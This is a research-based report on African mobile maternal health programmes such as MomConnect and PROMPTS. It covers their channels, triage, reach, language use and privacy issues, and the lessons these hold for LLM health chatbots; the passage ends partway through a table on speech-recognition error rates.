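# Safety requirements for health chatbots in multilingual African settings: lessons from mobile health programmes

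## How do phone health services in Africa work?

A mobile health programme gives people health information or support by phone, through text messages, recorded voice or WhatsApp. Health ministries, charities and universities have run these programmes in Africa since about 2010, and the best-known ones serve pregnant women and mothers of young babies. Typically, a woman gets a few short messages a week, timed to her stage of pregnancy. They cover topics such as when to go for the next check-up, what to pack for the birth and which symptoms mean she should go to hospital at once. Many programmes also have a helpdesk that replies to users' questions and complaints.

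Until recently, people wrote all of this text, even when software sent it. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, instead write a new reply to each message. A health chatbot is a service in which an LLM answers the public's health questions. Two of Africa's largest maternal health programmes, in South Africa and Kenya, now use LLMs. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying the older services' delivery logs, auditing their replies and testing their effects in trials. Their findings can help to decide what evidence to require of a health chatbot before millions of women rely on it.

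### The channels

Text messages (SMS) work on every handset, need no internet and stay on the phone until the user reads them. Users must be able to read, and to write if they want to ask something. A standard SMS holds 160 characters, and *A Tailored mHealth Intervention for Improving Antenatal Care Seeking* describes a South African project for pregnant teenagers and young women that kept every message to that length. Longer texts are sent as several messages, and the sender pays for each. A message containing letters outside the basic SMS alphabet, such as the ɛ and ɔ of Twi, a major language of Ghana, can hold only 70 characters. Some programmes arrange for the networks to carry replies free of charge, but in others, users without airtime cannot send questions.

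USSD (Unstructured Supplementary Service Data) is the system behind the short codes that people dial to check an airtime balance. The phone shows a series of menus, and the user answers each one with a number. USSD also works on any handset, but the session closes if the user takes too long or the signal drops, and the user has to start again. No advice stays on the phone afterwards. USSD therefore suits registration better than teaching. To register a woman with MomConnect, the South African programme, a nurse dials a free USSD line and enters the woman's identity number, phone number, preferred language, due date and HIV status, along with the clinic's code, according to the Million Lives Club. The service therefore holds sensitive data about her before it sends its first message. All registration ran this way when Digital Impact Alliance published *MomConnect, Praekelt Foundation* (2018).

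Recorded voice, or IVR (interactive voice response), requires no reading, but somebody has to pick up at the right moment, on a charged phone with a signal, and listen to the end. A staffed hotline connects callers to a health worker. Malawi has had one since 2011, called Chipatala Cha Pa Foni ("health centre by phone"), and women there who own no phone can call it from a phone that the project has given to a village volunteer (Sowon, Maliwichi and colleagues, 2024, *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*).

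WhatsApp can carry long texts, pictures and voice notes, but it requires a smartphone and a data connection. Sowon and colleagues cite figures showing that about 51% of mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa are smartphones and 41% are basic phones. Most smartphone owners live in towns. Reach Digital Health, the non-profit that runs MomConnect's technology, reports ten times as much engagement on WhatsApp as on SMS. Women with smartphones also differ from women without them in income and schooling, so the channel may not explain all of the difference in engagement. SMS and USSD reach more people, but the Digital Impact Alliance described their costs at scale as high.

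### Four programmes

South Africa's National Department of Health has run MomConnect since 2014. *Digital health in South Africa* (Pillay and Motsoaledi, 2018), written from within the department, describes twice-weekly texts and a helpdesk that forwards complaints and compliments to local coordinators, who take them up with the clinic or health worker concerned. Messages go out in 11 languages and continue after the birth. By 2026 the programme had supported more than 5.2 million mothers, according to ITU's *MomConnect*, a project listing from the UN's telecommunications agency. The programme now runs on SMS and WhatsApp, with USSD listed as a former channel. Reach is handing the technology over to the government in phases.

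PROMPTS is run by Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Nairobi. It grew out of a checklist that community health workers used with women after birth. There were too few workers for home visits, so Jacaranda moved the questions to SMS. In the early years, women joined by texting MIMBA, Swahili for pregnancy, to a free number. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, tested a version that sent women 10 to 40 messages a month during pregnancy and about 10 a month in the baby's first year. Software and clinical staff share the work of answering women's questions.

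Mobile WACh, also in Kenya, is a series of research projects by the University of Washington, Kenyatta National Hospital and partners, in which nurses type the answers themselves. *SMS messaging to improve retention and viral suppression* describes one of its trials, which compared one-way texts, two-way texts and no texts among pregnant women with HIV. In the largest recent project, Mobile WACh NEO, 12 nurses at six clinics answered during office hours. *Associations between text communication engagement and maternal-neonatal outcomes* (Peng, Wetzler and colleagues, 2025) reports that women sent a median of 24 messages each and received a median of 14 replies from nurses. If a woman's baby died, staff moved her, with her agreement, to a separate set of messages with condolences and no baby advice. *Risk factors for stillbirth and neonatal mortality* reports that women who could not read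 or write could join an earlier pilot if they had someone they trusted to help.

Mobile Midwife, part of a programme called MOTECH, began in rural Ghana in 2010 under the Grameen Foundation and the Ghana Health Service. It offered up to 88 messages, as recordings in local languages or as SMS, at an hour the woman chose. *Mobile Technology for Community Health in Ghana* (LeFevre, Mohan and colleagues, 2017) explains that if she listened for less than 30 seconds, the system called again several times over the next two hours, then every other day until the next message was due. Even so, pregnant women received a quarter or less of the messages meant for them. Women without a phone could hear their messages by calling a free number from someone else's. It is less clear who answered women's questions. Maliwichi, Chigona and Sowon (2021), in *Appropriation of mHealth Interventions for Maternal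 Health Care in Sub-Saharan Africa*, say MOTECH had a hotline, but the support desk that LeFevre's team describe served health workers who had trouble with the data system.

### One message through the PROMPTS helpdesk

A mother might text at night that her week-old baby will not feed. This is a danger sign, a symptom that calls for immediate care. In the system that Vatsa and colleagues describe, software first labels her message by topic and priority. Sorting messages by urgency is called triage, and it determines what happens next. The system sends automated guidance in roughly 86% of cases and passes the rest to trained clinical agents, who work day and night and answer high-priority cases within a minute.

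If the software labels her text as urgent, a person replies almost at once. If it labels the text as an ordinary question about breastfeeding, she may get sound general advice but no instruction to go to hospital. The one-minute figure covers only the messages that the software recognised as urgent.

The number of questions Jacaranda receives has grown since the trial. It used to get fewer than 100 a day and now gets 15,000, its technology director told NPR (*Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?*, 2026). The system flags about 7% of messages, or about 1,050 a day, as possibly urgent and puts them in a special queue, where a nurse can see the woman's earlier questions and phone her. The director said these messages bypass the AI, but they do so only after the AI has flagged them. A team of 18 nurses handles the queue round the clock and also audits the automatic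 answers. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher whom NPR interviewed, asked whether anybody would notice if the system took an urgent message for a routine one, and how quickly. NPR mentions the audits but doesn't say how soon they would catch such a mistake.

Delays at the help desk also lead some women to repeat their questions. Williams (2026) writes in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* that in 2024 Jacaranda noticed a small group of mothers who had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. They were mostly resending the same question, because the model's confidence had been too low for it to answer and the human queue was slow. Jacaranda retrained the model to cover more topics, and waiting times fell. However, nurses no longer see the questions on those topics before the answers are sent.

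### What changes when an LLM writes the answer

When a service uses a fixed message library, clinicians write each text and others can check it before any mother sees it. In the South African project for young women, translators put the English messages into isiXhosa and Afrikaans, then back into English to expose errors. Some errors can remain, but anyone can find them by reading the library, and correcting a message once fixes it for everyone. It is more common for a woman to receive a correct text that doesn't answer her question.

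An LLM removes the limits of a prewritten message library, but also the safeguard of reviewing messages in advance. It writes new text for each user, takes questions on any subject, and holds a conversation in which the user can add facts, object or change her story. Because it writes each answer only when she asks, nobody has reviewed the text beforehand. The answer can be fluent but give a wrong dose, in a language that no clinician on the team reads. Smisha Agarwal, who directs digital health at Johns Hopkins University, gave NPR the case in favour: "What the LLM really changes is the direction of conversation." Instead of receiving what a ministry thinks she should know, a mother can start with what she wants to know, in private, including questions she might never put to a nurse.

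Real services fall between these two designs. MomConnect's Ask-A-Question, which Reach built with the research organisation IDinsight, uses LLMs to interpret misspelt or incomplete questions, match them to a list of frequently asked ones, and pass urgent cases to the helpdesk. Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* reports 83% accuracy in matching questions and 85% in detecting urgency. The urgency figure combines missed emergencies with harmless messages flagged as urgent, so it does not show how many women in danger got a routine reply. Reach reports more than 880,000 questions by 2025, but its conference abstract, *AI-Powered Personalisation at Scale* (2026), reports over 600,000 by May of that year. About 100,000 urgent queries had needed a person by then, which is between a ninth and a sixth of all questions, depending on which total is right.

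PROMPTS has moved further from the fixed library. Its first AI program, in 2019, sorted texts by urgency and sent pre-written replies, according to IDRC, a Canadian research funder. IDRC helped pay for the program's successor, UlizaLlama, an LLM for health questions in Swahili that was finished in 2024. By 2026 the service ran on Gemma, a family of open models from Google, which Jacaranda had adapted to African languages. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, the service's entry in a competition for social ventures, says that the system answers common questions automatically and passes riskier ones to nurses. By Jacaranda's count, PROMPTS had reached 4.4 million mothers in Kenya, Ghana, Tanzania and Nigeria as of 20 November 2026. The newest site is Kano, in northern Nigeria, where eHealth Africa (2026) and Jacaranda launched the service in Hausa and English in March.

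### What a message can change, and how researchers measure it

Specialists in maternal health often explain deaths from treatable conditions with the three delays model. A sick woman can lose time in deciding to seek care, in reaching a clinic or hospital, and in receiving proper treatment there. Phone advice mainly helps with the decision to seek care. It can help a little with the journey, as when PROMPTS tells women to save money for transport before the birth, but it can do almost nothing about a ward with no blood or no doctor. About 6,000 women die each year in Kenya from causes related to pregnancy or birth, and NPR cites an estimate that almost a third of these deaths are linked to delays in seeking care. Most of the problem would therefore still depend on ambulances and hospitals, even if a chatbot made no mistakes.

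Researchers prefer to test whether a service changes anything with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who is offered it, so that the groups differ only by luck and by the offer. They often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average and allow comparison between different scales. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, and ranges calculated this way would include the true effect in 95 of 100 repeated trials. In the PROMPTS trial, which randomised 40 Kenyan health facilities, the offer of the service raised women's knowledge score by 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.12. The effect is probably real but certainly small, since it would move a woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

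### Which lessons carry over to chatbots

Much of what limits an SMS service still applies when an LLM writes the messages. A woman uses the same handset, with the same battery and patchy signal. She often mixes languages when she writes, and Microsoft Research worked with Jacaranda on models for sorting such messages. Advice to go to hospital is only as useful as the care available there, so Agarwal expects these services to do best where the health system already functions.

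The costs of phone services are also relevant to chatbots. The Mulago Foundation, one of the funders, estimates in *Jacaranda Health* that PROMPTS costs about $2.50 per mother, of which Kenyan counties pay a tenth and philanthropy pays the rest. MomConnect's much lower figure of $0.38 per user per year covers only maintenance. Both programmes still rely on paid helpdesk staff.

A better model also does not protect a service from ordinary breakdowns. Williams reports that PROMPTS's response time in Ghana rose from under 2 seconds to as much as 45 seconds over one month. About 5% of the 27,000 mothers there had no pregnancy status on file, and the system kept trying to process their records, which slowed it for everyone. The usual outage alarms did not sound because nothing had gone offline.

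Other lessons may stop applying as the technology changes. Literacy could matter less if voice AI works in the languages people speak. Jacaranda is piloting voice features, and Turn.io, whose platform carries MomConnect, has made voice the focus of its 2026 programme for health services, according to TechCentral. An LLM on WhatsApp is also far less limited in message length and topics than an SMS library was.

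The trial results are the hardest to apply to LLM chatbots. The women in the PROMPTS trial joined in late 2021 and gave their last answers in August 2022, and they were using the service about two years before it had an LLM. PROMPTS has also changed its underlying model at least once since 2024, whereas a message library stays the same until somebody edits it. A test of one model is weak evidence about the next.

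## Whom do these services reach, and whom do they lose?

MomConnect registered 532,030 South African women in 2016, making it one of the largest maternal messaging programmes in the world. Its system records every attempt to register, every text that a phone network delivers and every request to stop. The records from August 2014 to April 2017 show how many women the programme missed and at which step.

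### From the clinic to the helpdesk

Women and nurses used USSD menus for MomConnect registration. In 2016 people tried to register from 426,631 phone numbers, and 26% of these numbers were never successfully registered. The rest took 4.3 sessions on average, partly because menus timed out. By early 2017 MomConnect was registering 64% of the women who came to a public clinic for their first antenatal visit, up from 40% in 2015. If every attempt had worked, it would have registered about 86% of these women, or nearly all who owned a phone.

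About 80% of the expected texts arrived. The rate ranged from 71% on the Telkom network to 82% on MTN. The most common reason for failure was that a text expired before the phone could receive it, probably because nobody was using the number any more. Of the women registered in 2016, 10% dropped out because their texts kept failing, and another 5% opted out by SMS. The remaining 85% went on to receive messages about the baby, but the logs don't record whether anyone read them.

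Xiong, Kamunyori and Sebidi (2018), in *The MomConnect helpdesk*, found that only about 8% of registered users had ever written to the helpdesk. The table applies all these rates to 100 women at a first antenatal visit.

| Step | Women out of 100 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Come for a first antenatal visit | 100 | Starting point |
| Own a mobile phone | 83–89 | Estimates from surveys |
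| Try to register, or have a nurse try | about 86 | Early 2017 coverage, 2016 failure rate |
| Complete registration | 64 | Early 2017 |
| Still get messages after the birth | about 54 | 2016 rates of drop-out and opt-out |
| Ever write to the helpdesk | about 5 | Helpdesk records, published in 2018 |

These figures come from different periods, so no single group of 100 women went through all these steps. The failure rate is also per phone number, not per woman. Nurses and other staff used their own devices to register 46% of the women, at more than nine women per device. A woman whose own phone timed out may have been registered on a nurse's device instead, so registration may have lost fewer women than the table shows.

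However, the table leaves out women who never go to a clinic. A woman who signed up by herself got only six messages, mostly urging her to go to one. She received the full set once a clinic had confirmed her pregnancy.

New MomConnect registrations fell by more than half between 2016 and 2022, to 243,952, or about a quarter of South Africa's registered births, according to *MomConnect – Quality-Based Messaging RCT* (Kastrau, Symington and colleagues, 2024), a trial run by IDinsight. Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg and Pretoria, accounted for 40% of registrations in 2023 but only 23% of births in 2022. Kastrau's team suggest that clinics there comply more strictly with the national health department's instruction to register women because they are closer to the department. If so, a woman's access to any chatbot inside MomConnect depends first on whether a nurse signs her up.

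### Voice calls in Ghana

MOTECH, the Ghanaian programme, lost far more of its messages. According to LeFevre and colleagues, women received 29% of the messages meant for them in the first three months of pregnancy and only 9% between six and twelve months after the birth. They received 12% of the messages about danger signs after birth. Lack of interest doesn't explain these losses, because during pregnancy women listened to at least half of each message for more than 80% of the messages that reached them. After the birth, this fell to around half of the messages.

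Nearly everyone had chosen recorded voice over SMS, but the programme's two phone lines for voice could carry only 60 calls at once. In a test with 20,000 subscribers, the system handled SMS well, but voice calls became a bottleneck. Patchy networks, uncharged phones and software faults probably made things worse, though the way the system logged failed calls made it impossible to tell how much each contributed. LeFevre's team suggest SMS or USSD as alternatives, but about 30% of Ghanaians could read little or nothing, and many of them could not have used those channels.

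MOTECH also received questions it hadn't planned for. For the first half of the programme, women brought health questions to a support centre whose staff weren't trained to answer them, until the Grameen Foundation passed users' enquiries to district health teams. A chatbot can take such questions at any hour, but a voice version still works only if the user's phone is charged and has a signal. Its logs also need to give a reason for each failure, or its operators will know as little about the causes as MOTECH's did.

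### Who drops out and who stays silent

MomConnect was more likely to lose contact with women who did not speak English, women under 25 and women without a South African identity card. In six of the nine provinces, more than a quarter of users gave no identity number, which may mean that many were foreign nationals. Most South African phones are prepaid, and people change numbers often. At the time, women could not update their numbers with MomConnect, so those who changed numbers could lose the service without deciding to leave it.

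Women who opted out were younger and less likely to speak English, but more likely to have a South African identity card. Perhaps messages in languages other than English served women less well. The logs don't show whether this is so, because most women who opted out gave only "other" as their reason.

Poorer women may never join these services. *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool* (Ochieng’, Hariharan and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 738 women in two of Nairobi's informal settlements, 45% of whom had enrolled in PROMPTS. Women who were older, better off or college-educated were more likely to have enrolled. The researchers interviewed by phone, so they probably missed many of the women who were hardest to reach.

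Of those enrolled in PROMPTS, 87% had sent it at least one message, compared with the 8% who used MomConnect's helpdesk. The gap is less striking than it looks because PROMPTS asks women every month to rate their clinic, and a reply presumably counts as a message. Texting PROMPTS is also free.

Mobile WACh NEO, the Kenyan project in which nurses answer by text, gives a better picture of who writes. Peng and colleagues report that 93% of women sent at least one message. Younger women, unmarried women, first-time mothers and women with secondary education wrote more than others. The third of women with the least social support wrote least, sending 0.28 messages a day compared with 0.35 for the third with the most support. Over the typical 14 weeks in the project, that is about 27 messages compared with 34.

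The difference is modest, but it matters for any service that waits for users to ask. A woman with nobody to turn to may need a nurse's advice most but write less often, so operators can't treat her silence as a sign that all is well. An earlier Kenyan texting project, WelTel, found the opposite pattern for age and schooling, with younger and more educated women replying less. Peng's team think this may be because WelTel was not designed for conversation. Neither result is much evidence about women who cannot read, because more than 99% of the women in Mobile WACh NEO could read and write texts unaided.

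Women sent the most messages in the week of the birth, an average of 4.5 compared with 1.6 per week earlier in the project. Most newborn deaths in the trial also occurred in the first week of life, so losing contact because of a dead battery or a lost SIM card does the most harm then.

### After a pregnancy loss

MomConnect asked women who opted out to pick a reason. Miscarriage accounted for 12% of opt-outs, stillbirth for 10% and the death of a baby for 7%. The total was 29%, or about 7,200 women in 2016. The system kept sending these women advice for a pregnancy or baby they no longer had until they texted to opt out.

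Many bereaved women probably never reported their loss to MomConnect. The 7,200 who did were about 1.4% of the women registered that year. In Mobile WACh NEO, staff switched 2.8% of women to messages for bereaved mothers, although the project enrolled women only from the 28th week of pregnancy and followed them for six weeks after the birth. The two countries differ, but MomConnect should have seen a higher share because it also covered early pregnancy, when miscarriage is most common. Some women may have chosen "other" as their reason or stopped using the number. Kastrau's interviewers, who phoned women about seven weeks after the due date, found that some of the babies had died.

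When nurses in Mobile WACh NEO learned at a study visit that a mother had lost her baby, they switched her to four weeks of condolence messages, so she didn't have to stop the usual messages herself. A national programme can't visit everyone, but it could learn of losses from hospitals. *Self-enrolment antenatal health promotion data* (Heekes, Tiffin and colleagues, 2018) discusses combining MomConnect registrations with clinical records in the Western Cape to give the health system better information about pregnancies. The same link could also be used to notify the messaging service of a stillbirth.

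A woman may mention a pregnancy loss to a chatbot in passing, for instance while asking how long she will bleed. The chatbot has to pass the news to the system that schedules her messages. Otherwise, however kind the chatbot's reply, the system will still have her due date and may send a cheerful text about week 30 the next morning. Someone should confirm the loss with her before anything changes, because condolences sent by mistake would be cruel too. She should also be able to keep asking questions, since she may need medical care herself.

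### Shared phones and private messages

A phone number doesn't always identify one woman. In MOTECH, 15% of women who enrolled during pregnancy and 23% of those who enrolled after the birth shared a phone, and LeFevre's team found many women listed under the same number. *Closing the digital divide for refugee women*, by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes refugee women who rely on a household phone or a male relative's smartphone. In Ethiopia, women who use the internet are much more likely than men to do so on someone else's phone, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* (2026).

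Some messages meant for pregnant women also went to strangers. Some people Kastrau's interviewers reached said they had no child. Either the phone number had a new owner or someone had entered it wrongly at the clinic.

Women are often happy for others to read the texts. Measured Design's case study *MomConnect* cites a survey of 2,000 MomConnect users in which 81% had shared messages with family or friends. There is no harm in a husband reading advice on what to pack for the birth, and it may help if he pays for transport.

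A text about HIV medicine can reveal a woman's HIV status to whoever picks up the phone. It is unclear how often this happens. The studies of MomConnect's and MOTECH's reach measured whether messages arrived and, in Ghana, whether somebody listened, but not who received them.

Evidence on partner violence is also limited. In Mobile WACh NEO, 3.6% of women reported violence by a partner in the month before they joined. These women sent 0.30 messages a day, compared with 0.32 for other women. This is mildly reassuring, since it gives no sign that fear kept them from writing. But all the women in the study had agreed to exchange texts, and a woman whose partner checks her phone might well have refused. The study also did not examine whether any message led to violence.

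Chatbots make the privacy problem worse in two ways. First, programmes mostly text general advice, whereas a chat contains the woman's own words, which may be about an infection, an abortion or a beating, and anyone who opens the chat can read them. Second, many services use earlier messages to tailor the next answer. If two women share a number, the chatbot could answer one of them using the other's due date or medical history. She would then get the wrong advice and might learn something the other woman wanted to keep private. Briefly asking who is writing would lower this risk, as would leaving HIV and similar topics out of any message the woman has not asked for.

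### What WhatsApp gains, and whom it leaves out

MomConnect moved to WhatsApp mainly to save money. According to Measured Design, SMS was costing about $100,000 a month, more than 40% of the programme's spending. By 2019 the bill had fallen to $60,000, even though the service had grown and now continued into the baby's second year.

Women also write more on WhatsApp than by SMS, but estimates of the difference vary widely. In the 2017 pilot, WhatsApp users sent 4.6 messages each and SMS users sent 1.8. Measured Design puts the difference in engagement at 14% by 2019, while Reach Digital Health reports a tenfold difference. The sources may measure engagement differently.

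Kastrau and colleagues randomly assigned women whose phones could all run WhatsApp to receive similar content by WhatsApp or SMS, which ruled out differences between smartphone owners and other women as an explanation for the results. The WhatsApp group scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on health knowledge, enough to move a woman from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The number of antenatal visits did not differ detectably. SMS users sent 67 fewer messages on average, partly because they dialled a USSD code to read more on a topic, while WhatsApp users replied with a number, which counted as a message.

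SMS users in the trial were slightly more likely to say they had read every message in full, and 62% of them preferred to stay on SMS. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, paid for the study and helped choose its questions, but had no active role in the design or analysis.

The trial excluded women without a suitable phone, so it could not show what happens to them. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) estimates that 72% of women in sub-Saharan Africa owned a mobile phone in 2025 but only 35% used mobile internet. Women were 10% less likely than men to own a phone and 26% less likely to use mobile internet. The share of women online has risen since 2017, but the number offline has also grown, from 211 million to 226 million.

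Countries differ a great deal. The table uses survey results from GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025*, which did not cover South Africa.

| Country (2024) | Women who own a phone | Women who use mobile internet | Women who use it daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 93% | 43% | 34% |
| Nigeria | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Tanzania | 91% | 30% | 16% |
| Uganda | 85% | 24% | 13% |
| Senegal | 81% | 66% | 50% |
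| Ethiopia | 65% | 16% | 8% |
| Rwanda | 59% | 23% | 14% |

The middle column includes anyone who had been online in the past three months, even on a borrowed phone. Daily use matters more for a mother waiting to hear whether her baby needs a hospital. In Tanzania, an SMS service could reach about nine women in ten, but only about one in six goes online every day. These figures cover all adult women, and women of childbearing age may be better connected.

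The women WhatsApp doesn't reach are often those who live furthest from care. Only 34% of women in sub-Saharan Africa own a smartphone, according to the newer GSMA survey (ITWeb, 2026). The gender gap in internet use is 34% in the countryside and 21% in towns. Women who know about mobile internet but don't use it mostly cite handset prices, followed by trouble with reading or digital skills, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026).

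When MomConnect planned its move to WhatsApp, 56% of its users had an account. Older mothers in particular distrusted WhatsApp, complaining that they got no messages when they had no data. The programme therefore kept SMS running and let women switch between the two. LLMs can also answer questions over ordinary SMS, as in PROMPTS. If a programme offers its chatbot only on WhatsApp, women with basic phones will be left with the older service, and tests of the chatbot won't include them.

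## What languages do people write in?

When a woman joins MomConnect, she or a nurse picks one of 11 languages for the messages she will receive, but this choice does not reliably predict the language she writes in. For *Prevalence of code mixing in semi-formal patient communication in low resource languages*, Obrocka, Gqaza and colleagues (2019) randomly sampled 400 of the 182,000 questions users had sent to the helpdesk, and native speakers labelled the language of each.

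| Language | Women who chose it at registration | Questions written only in it |
|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7% | 76.5% |
| isiZulu | 20.3% | 4.5% |
| isiXhosa | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| Other languages | 15.5% | 4.5% |
| More than one language | Not an option | 11% |

A fifth of the women had chosen isiZulu at registration, but fewer than 5% of questions were in isiZulu alone. Another 11% used two or more languages, which linguists call code-mixing. With a sample of 400, the true share of English could be about four percentage points higher or lower, and the share of mixed questions about three. Both margins are far too small to explain the difference from the registration figures.

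The gap looks wider in other MomConnect records. Between October 2016 and July 2017, the helpdesk received 65,768 messages, and only 33% of the senders had chosen to receive texts in English. If they wrote in English as often as the women in the sample of 400, at least 43% of questions were written in English by women who had chosen another language.

The two sources give different shares of women choosing English, 56% and 33%, and the reason is unclear. The 56% figure is dated 2017 but covers 1.34 million women, so it probably includes everyone who had joined by then. The 33% figure covers only women who wrote to the helpdesk, and those who had chosen an African language may have written more often.

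Geography explains only a little of the difference. The share of women choosing English ranged from 28% to 78% between provinces, and Xiong and colleagues found that the language of helpdesk messages also varied by province. KwaZulu-Natal, where isiZulu is the main language, accounted for 28% of the messages but only 22% of registrations. But even if six in every 100 women moved from the province where English was chosen most to the one where it was chosen least, the national share choosing English would fall by only three percentage points.

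The language records may also be wrong. *Towards Automating Healthcare Question Answering in a Noisy Multilingual Low-Resource Setting* (Daniel, Brink and colleagues, 2019) used questions from the same helpdesk and described their language labels as unreliable.

### Messages in two languages at once

One woman wrote to the helpdesk: "why ningaphenduli if umuntu ebuza something". It means roughly "why don't you reply if a person asks something". She alternated between English and isiZulu almost word by word, using three words of each.

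Older language software usually identifies the language of a message, then passes it to tools built for that language. Neither English nor isiZulu would be the right choice for this message, which mixes the two. A tool for English would recognise "why", "if" and "something" but miss the complaint, which is in the word "ningaphenduli" (made up of "you", "not" and "reply"). A tool for isiZulu would find a person asking and somebody not replying, but might not recognise the message as a question.

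Obrocka's team tried to solve this problem with Polyglot, a program that can detect 196 languages. They split each question into four pieces and had Polyglot label each one. When it labelled a whole question as English, it was right every time in a check of 400. Its isiZulu label was right about 76% of the time. Of the questions it labelled as mixed, 65.5% were mixed, and most of the others were entirely in isiZulu. isiZulu and isiXhosa are closely related, and two or three words are often too few to tell them apart.

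Polyglot labelled 77.5% of questions in the random sample correctly. Labelling every question as English would have scored 76.5%, or four fewer correct labels out of 400. Overall accuracy can therefore be misleading, since the all-English rule scores well but gets every isiZulu question wrong.

An LLM can process a message that mixes languages without first assigning it to one language. The rest of the service may still need a language label, for example to choose a nurse who can take over or to set up speech recognition.

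People mix languages more in some places than in others. *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,719 messages from two WhatsApp groups, led by a medical facilitator, for young people with HIV in Nairobi's informal settlements. English alone accounted for 37% of messages and Swahili alone for 8%. At least 38% mixed two or more of English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang that draws on several languages. Almost no messages were in Sheng alone. These were chats among young people who knew each other, so messages to a clinic's helpdesk might be more formal.

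Sentiment in these groups also varied with language. Human readers judged 11% of the Swahili-only messages to be negative, compared with under 2% of the English-only ones, and about three-quarters of all negative messages contained some Swahili. The weaker LLMs in the study tended to rely on the English words in a mixed message and mistranslate the rest. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, did much better. A service that handles English best could therefore miss many of the messages that most need a person's attention.

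Simpler tools carry the same risk. A search of MomConnect messages from 2016 and 2017 using only English keywords found 71 reports of violence and mistreatment, but it could not find any that women had written entirely in another language.

### Why women choose English

The best evidence comes from interviews and small group discussions with MomConnect users in five provinces (Skinner, Delobelle and colleagues, 2018, *User assessments and the use of information from MomConnect*). Most women found the translations clear, but some isiXhosa speakers asked for English because the isiXhosa was too "deep", meaning old-fashioned or formal. One said she could at least look up an English word in a dictionary. The isiXhosa of the Western Cape also seemed to differ from that of the Eastern Cape. *A Stakeholder-Centered mHealth Implementation Inquiry Within the Digital Health Innovation Ecosystem* reports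 that pregnant women also preferred English and found the translations into their own languages "bombastic".

Some women chose English for other reasons. One asked the person registering her to select it because other people picked up her phone and read her messages. Others told Skinner's team that they had to choose English because their own language was not offered where they lived. The 11 languages often did not include those of migrants from elsewhere in Africa.

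Sometimes the recorded language was a mistake. One woman had selected Afrikaans by accident, and the system gave her no way to correct it. She registered again in English and then received both sets of messages, one of which she couldn't read. In the nine months of helpdesk records from 2016 and 2017, 351 messages were requests to change language.

These findings concern the language in which women wanted to receive messages. There is much less evidence about why they write in English. Among 22 young isiXhosa speakers, most preferred English for ordinary texting too, so the choice may have little to do with health services. Schooling could be one cause, since many South Africans learn to write mainly in English. Phone keyboards that autocorrect isiZulu into English could be another. Some women may think English sounds more educated, or may know a medical term only in English. One helpdesk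 question about the risk of pregnancy after a condom burst was written mostly in isiZulu and isiXhosa but used the English word "condom".

A woman may also write in English because she doubts that whoever reads her message will understand her own language. This is a guess, but a programme could test it cheaply by telling a randomly chosen group of users, in their own languages, that they may write however they like, and checking whether they use those languages more than other users do. If so, a service that judges demand by the messages it receives has been underestimating how many women want to use African languages.

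### Spelling and script

Even a message in one language can be hard for software to read if its spelling is unusual. The most detailed evidence on this comes from India, where many people type their languages in Roman letters instead of the usual script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs on 3,153 real WhatsApp questions sent to a maternal health charity in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Of the Hindi messages, 83% were in Roman letters. Each model had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to judge.

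The models did worse on text in Roman letters. Overall scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, fell by 1 to 8 points on average for the strongest models, and by as much as 24 points for some combinations of model and language. To check that the spelling was responsible, the researchers had 453 other health questions translated into each language and written in both scripts. Even with identical content, scores were about 5 points lower in Roman letters.

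Most of the extra errors were on non-emergencies. For the four best models, the share of these labelled as too vague rose from 13% in the usual script to 25% in Roman letters. Emergency recall, the share of true emergencies that the models recognised, barely changed, at 66.8% in the usual script and 65.4% in Roman letters. In Roman letters, the models were less likely to call an emergency harmless (15% compared with 21%) and more likely to call it vague. Calling an emergency vague may be the safer mistake, provided the service follows up every vague message with a question or passes it to a nurse.

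Cleaning up the spelling first can make a model miss more emergencies. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite every message in the usual script for its language and reason about it before choosing a label, the model's emergency recall on Roman-letter messages fell from 64% to 52%. Recall rose to 69% when GPT-4o did this only for messages it had first classified as too vague.

The size of these effects may not carry over to Africa. Khullar's team tested no African languages, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. Most African languages used in phone health programmes are also already written in Roman letters. The closest parallel would be users typing Amharic or Tigrinya, which have their own script, in Roman letters.

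The underlying problem does occur in African languages too, because people often spell the same word in several ways or leave out marks that change its meaning. In Yoruba, "oko" without its marks can mean farm, husband, vehicle or spear. In Igbo, "akwa" can mean cry, bed, cloth or egg. A human reader can usually tell from context which one the writer meant, but a short message may give little context. Users have good reasons to leave the marks out, because marks can be awkward to type and, like the special letters of Twi, can reduce the number of characters that fit in an SMS. Developers can measure the effect as Khullar's team did, by giving a model the same question in standard spelling and as women type it.

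### Can women speak instead?

Voice would avoid spelling and help women who cannot read at all or cannot read a language they speak. In *A qualitative study to explore strategies to improve the Road to Health*, about a South African child-health app in English and isiZulu, a participant said that some people from Venda may speak English but can't read it.

Older programmes could offer voice fairly easily because users only had to listen. *SMS versus voice messaging to deliver MNCH communication in rural Malawi* describes a service that recorded maternal health messages in Chichewa and Chiyao and offered the same content by SMS. A chatbot that takes spoken questions must also understand the user, and most do this by turning speech into text. Transcription errors are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words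 spoken. It can exceed 100% if the software adds many words.

*AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on code-mixed speech from YouTube and podcasts in 12 languages. The best system averaged 36%, and the others averaged between 51% and 60%. The table gives results for six of the languages.

| Language | Error rate of the best system | Error rate of the worst system |
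|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 25% | 52% |
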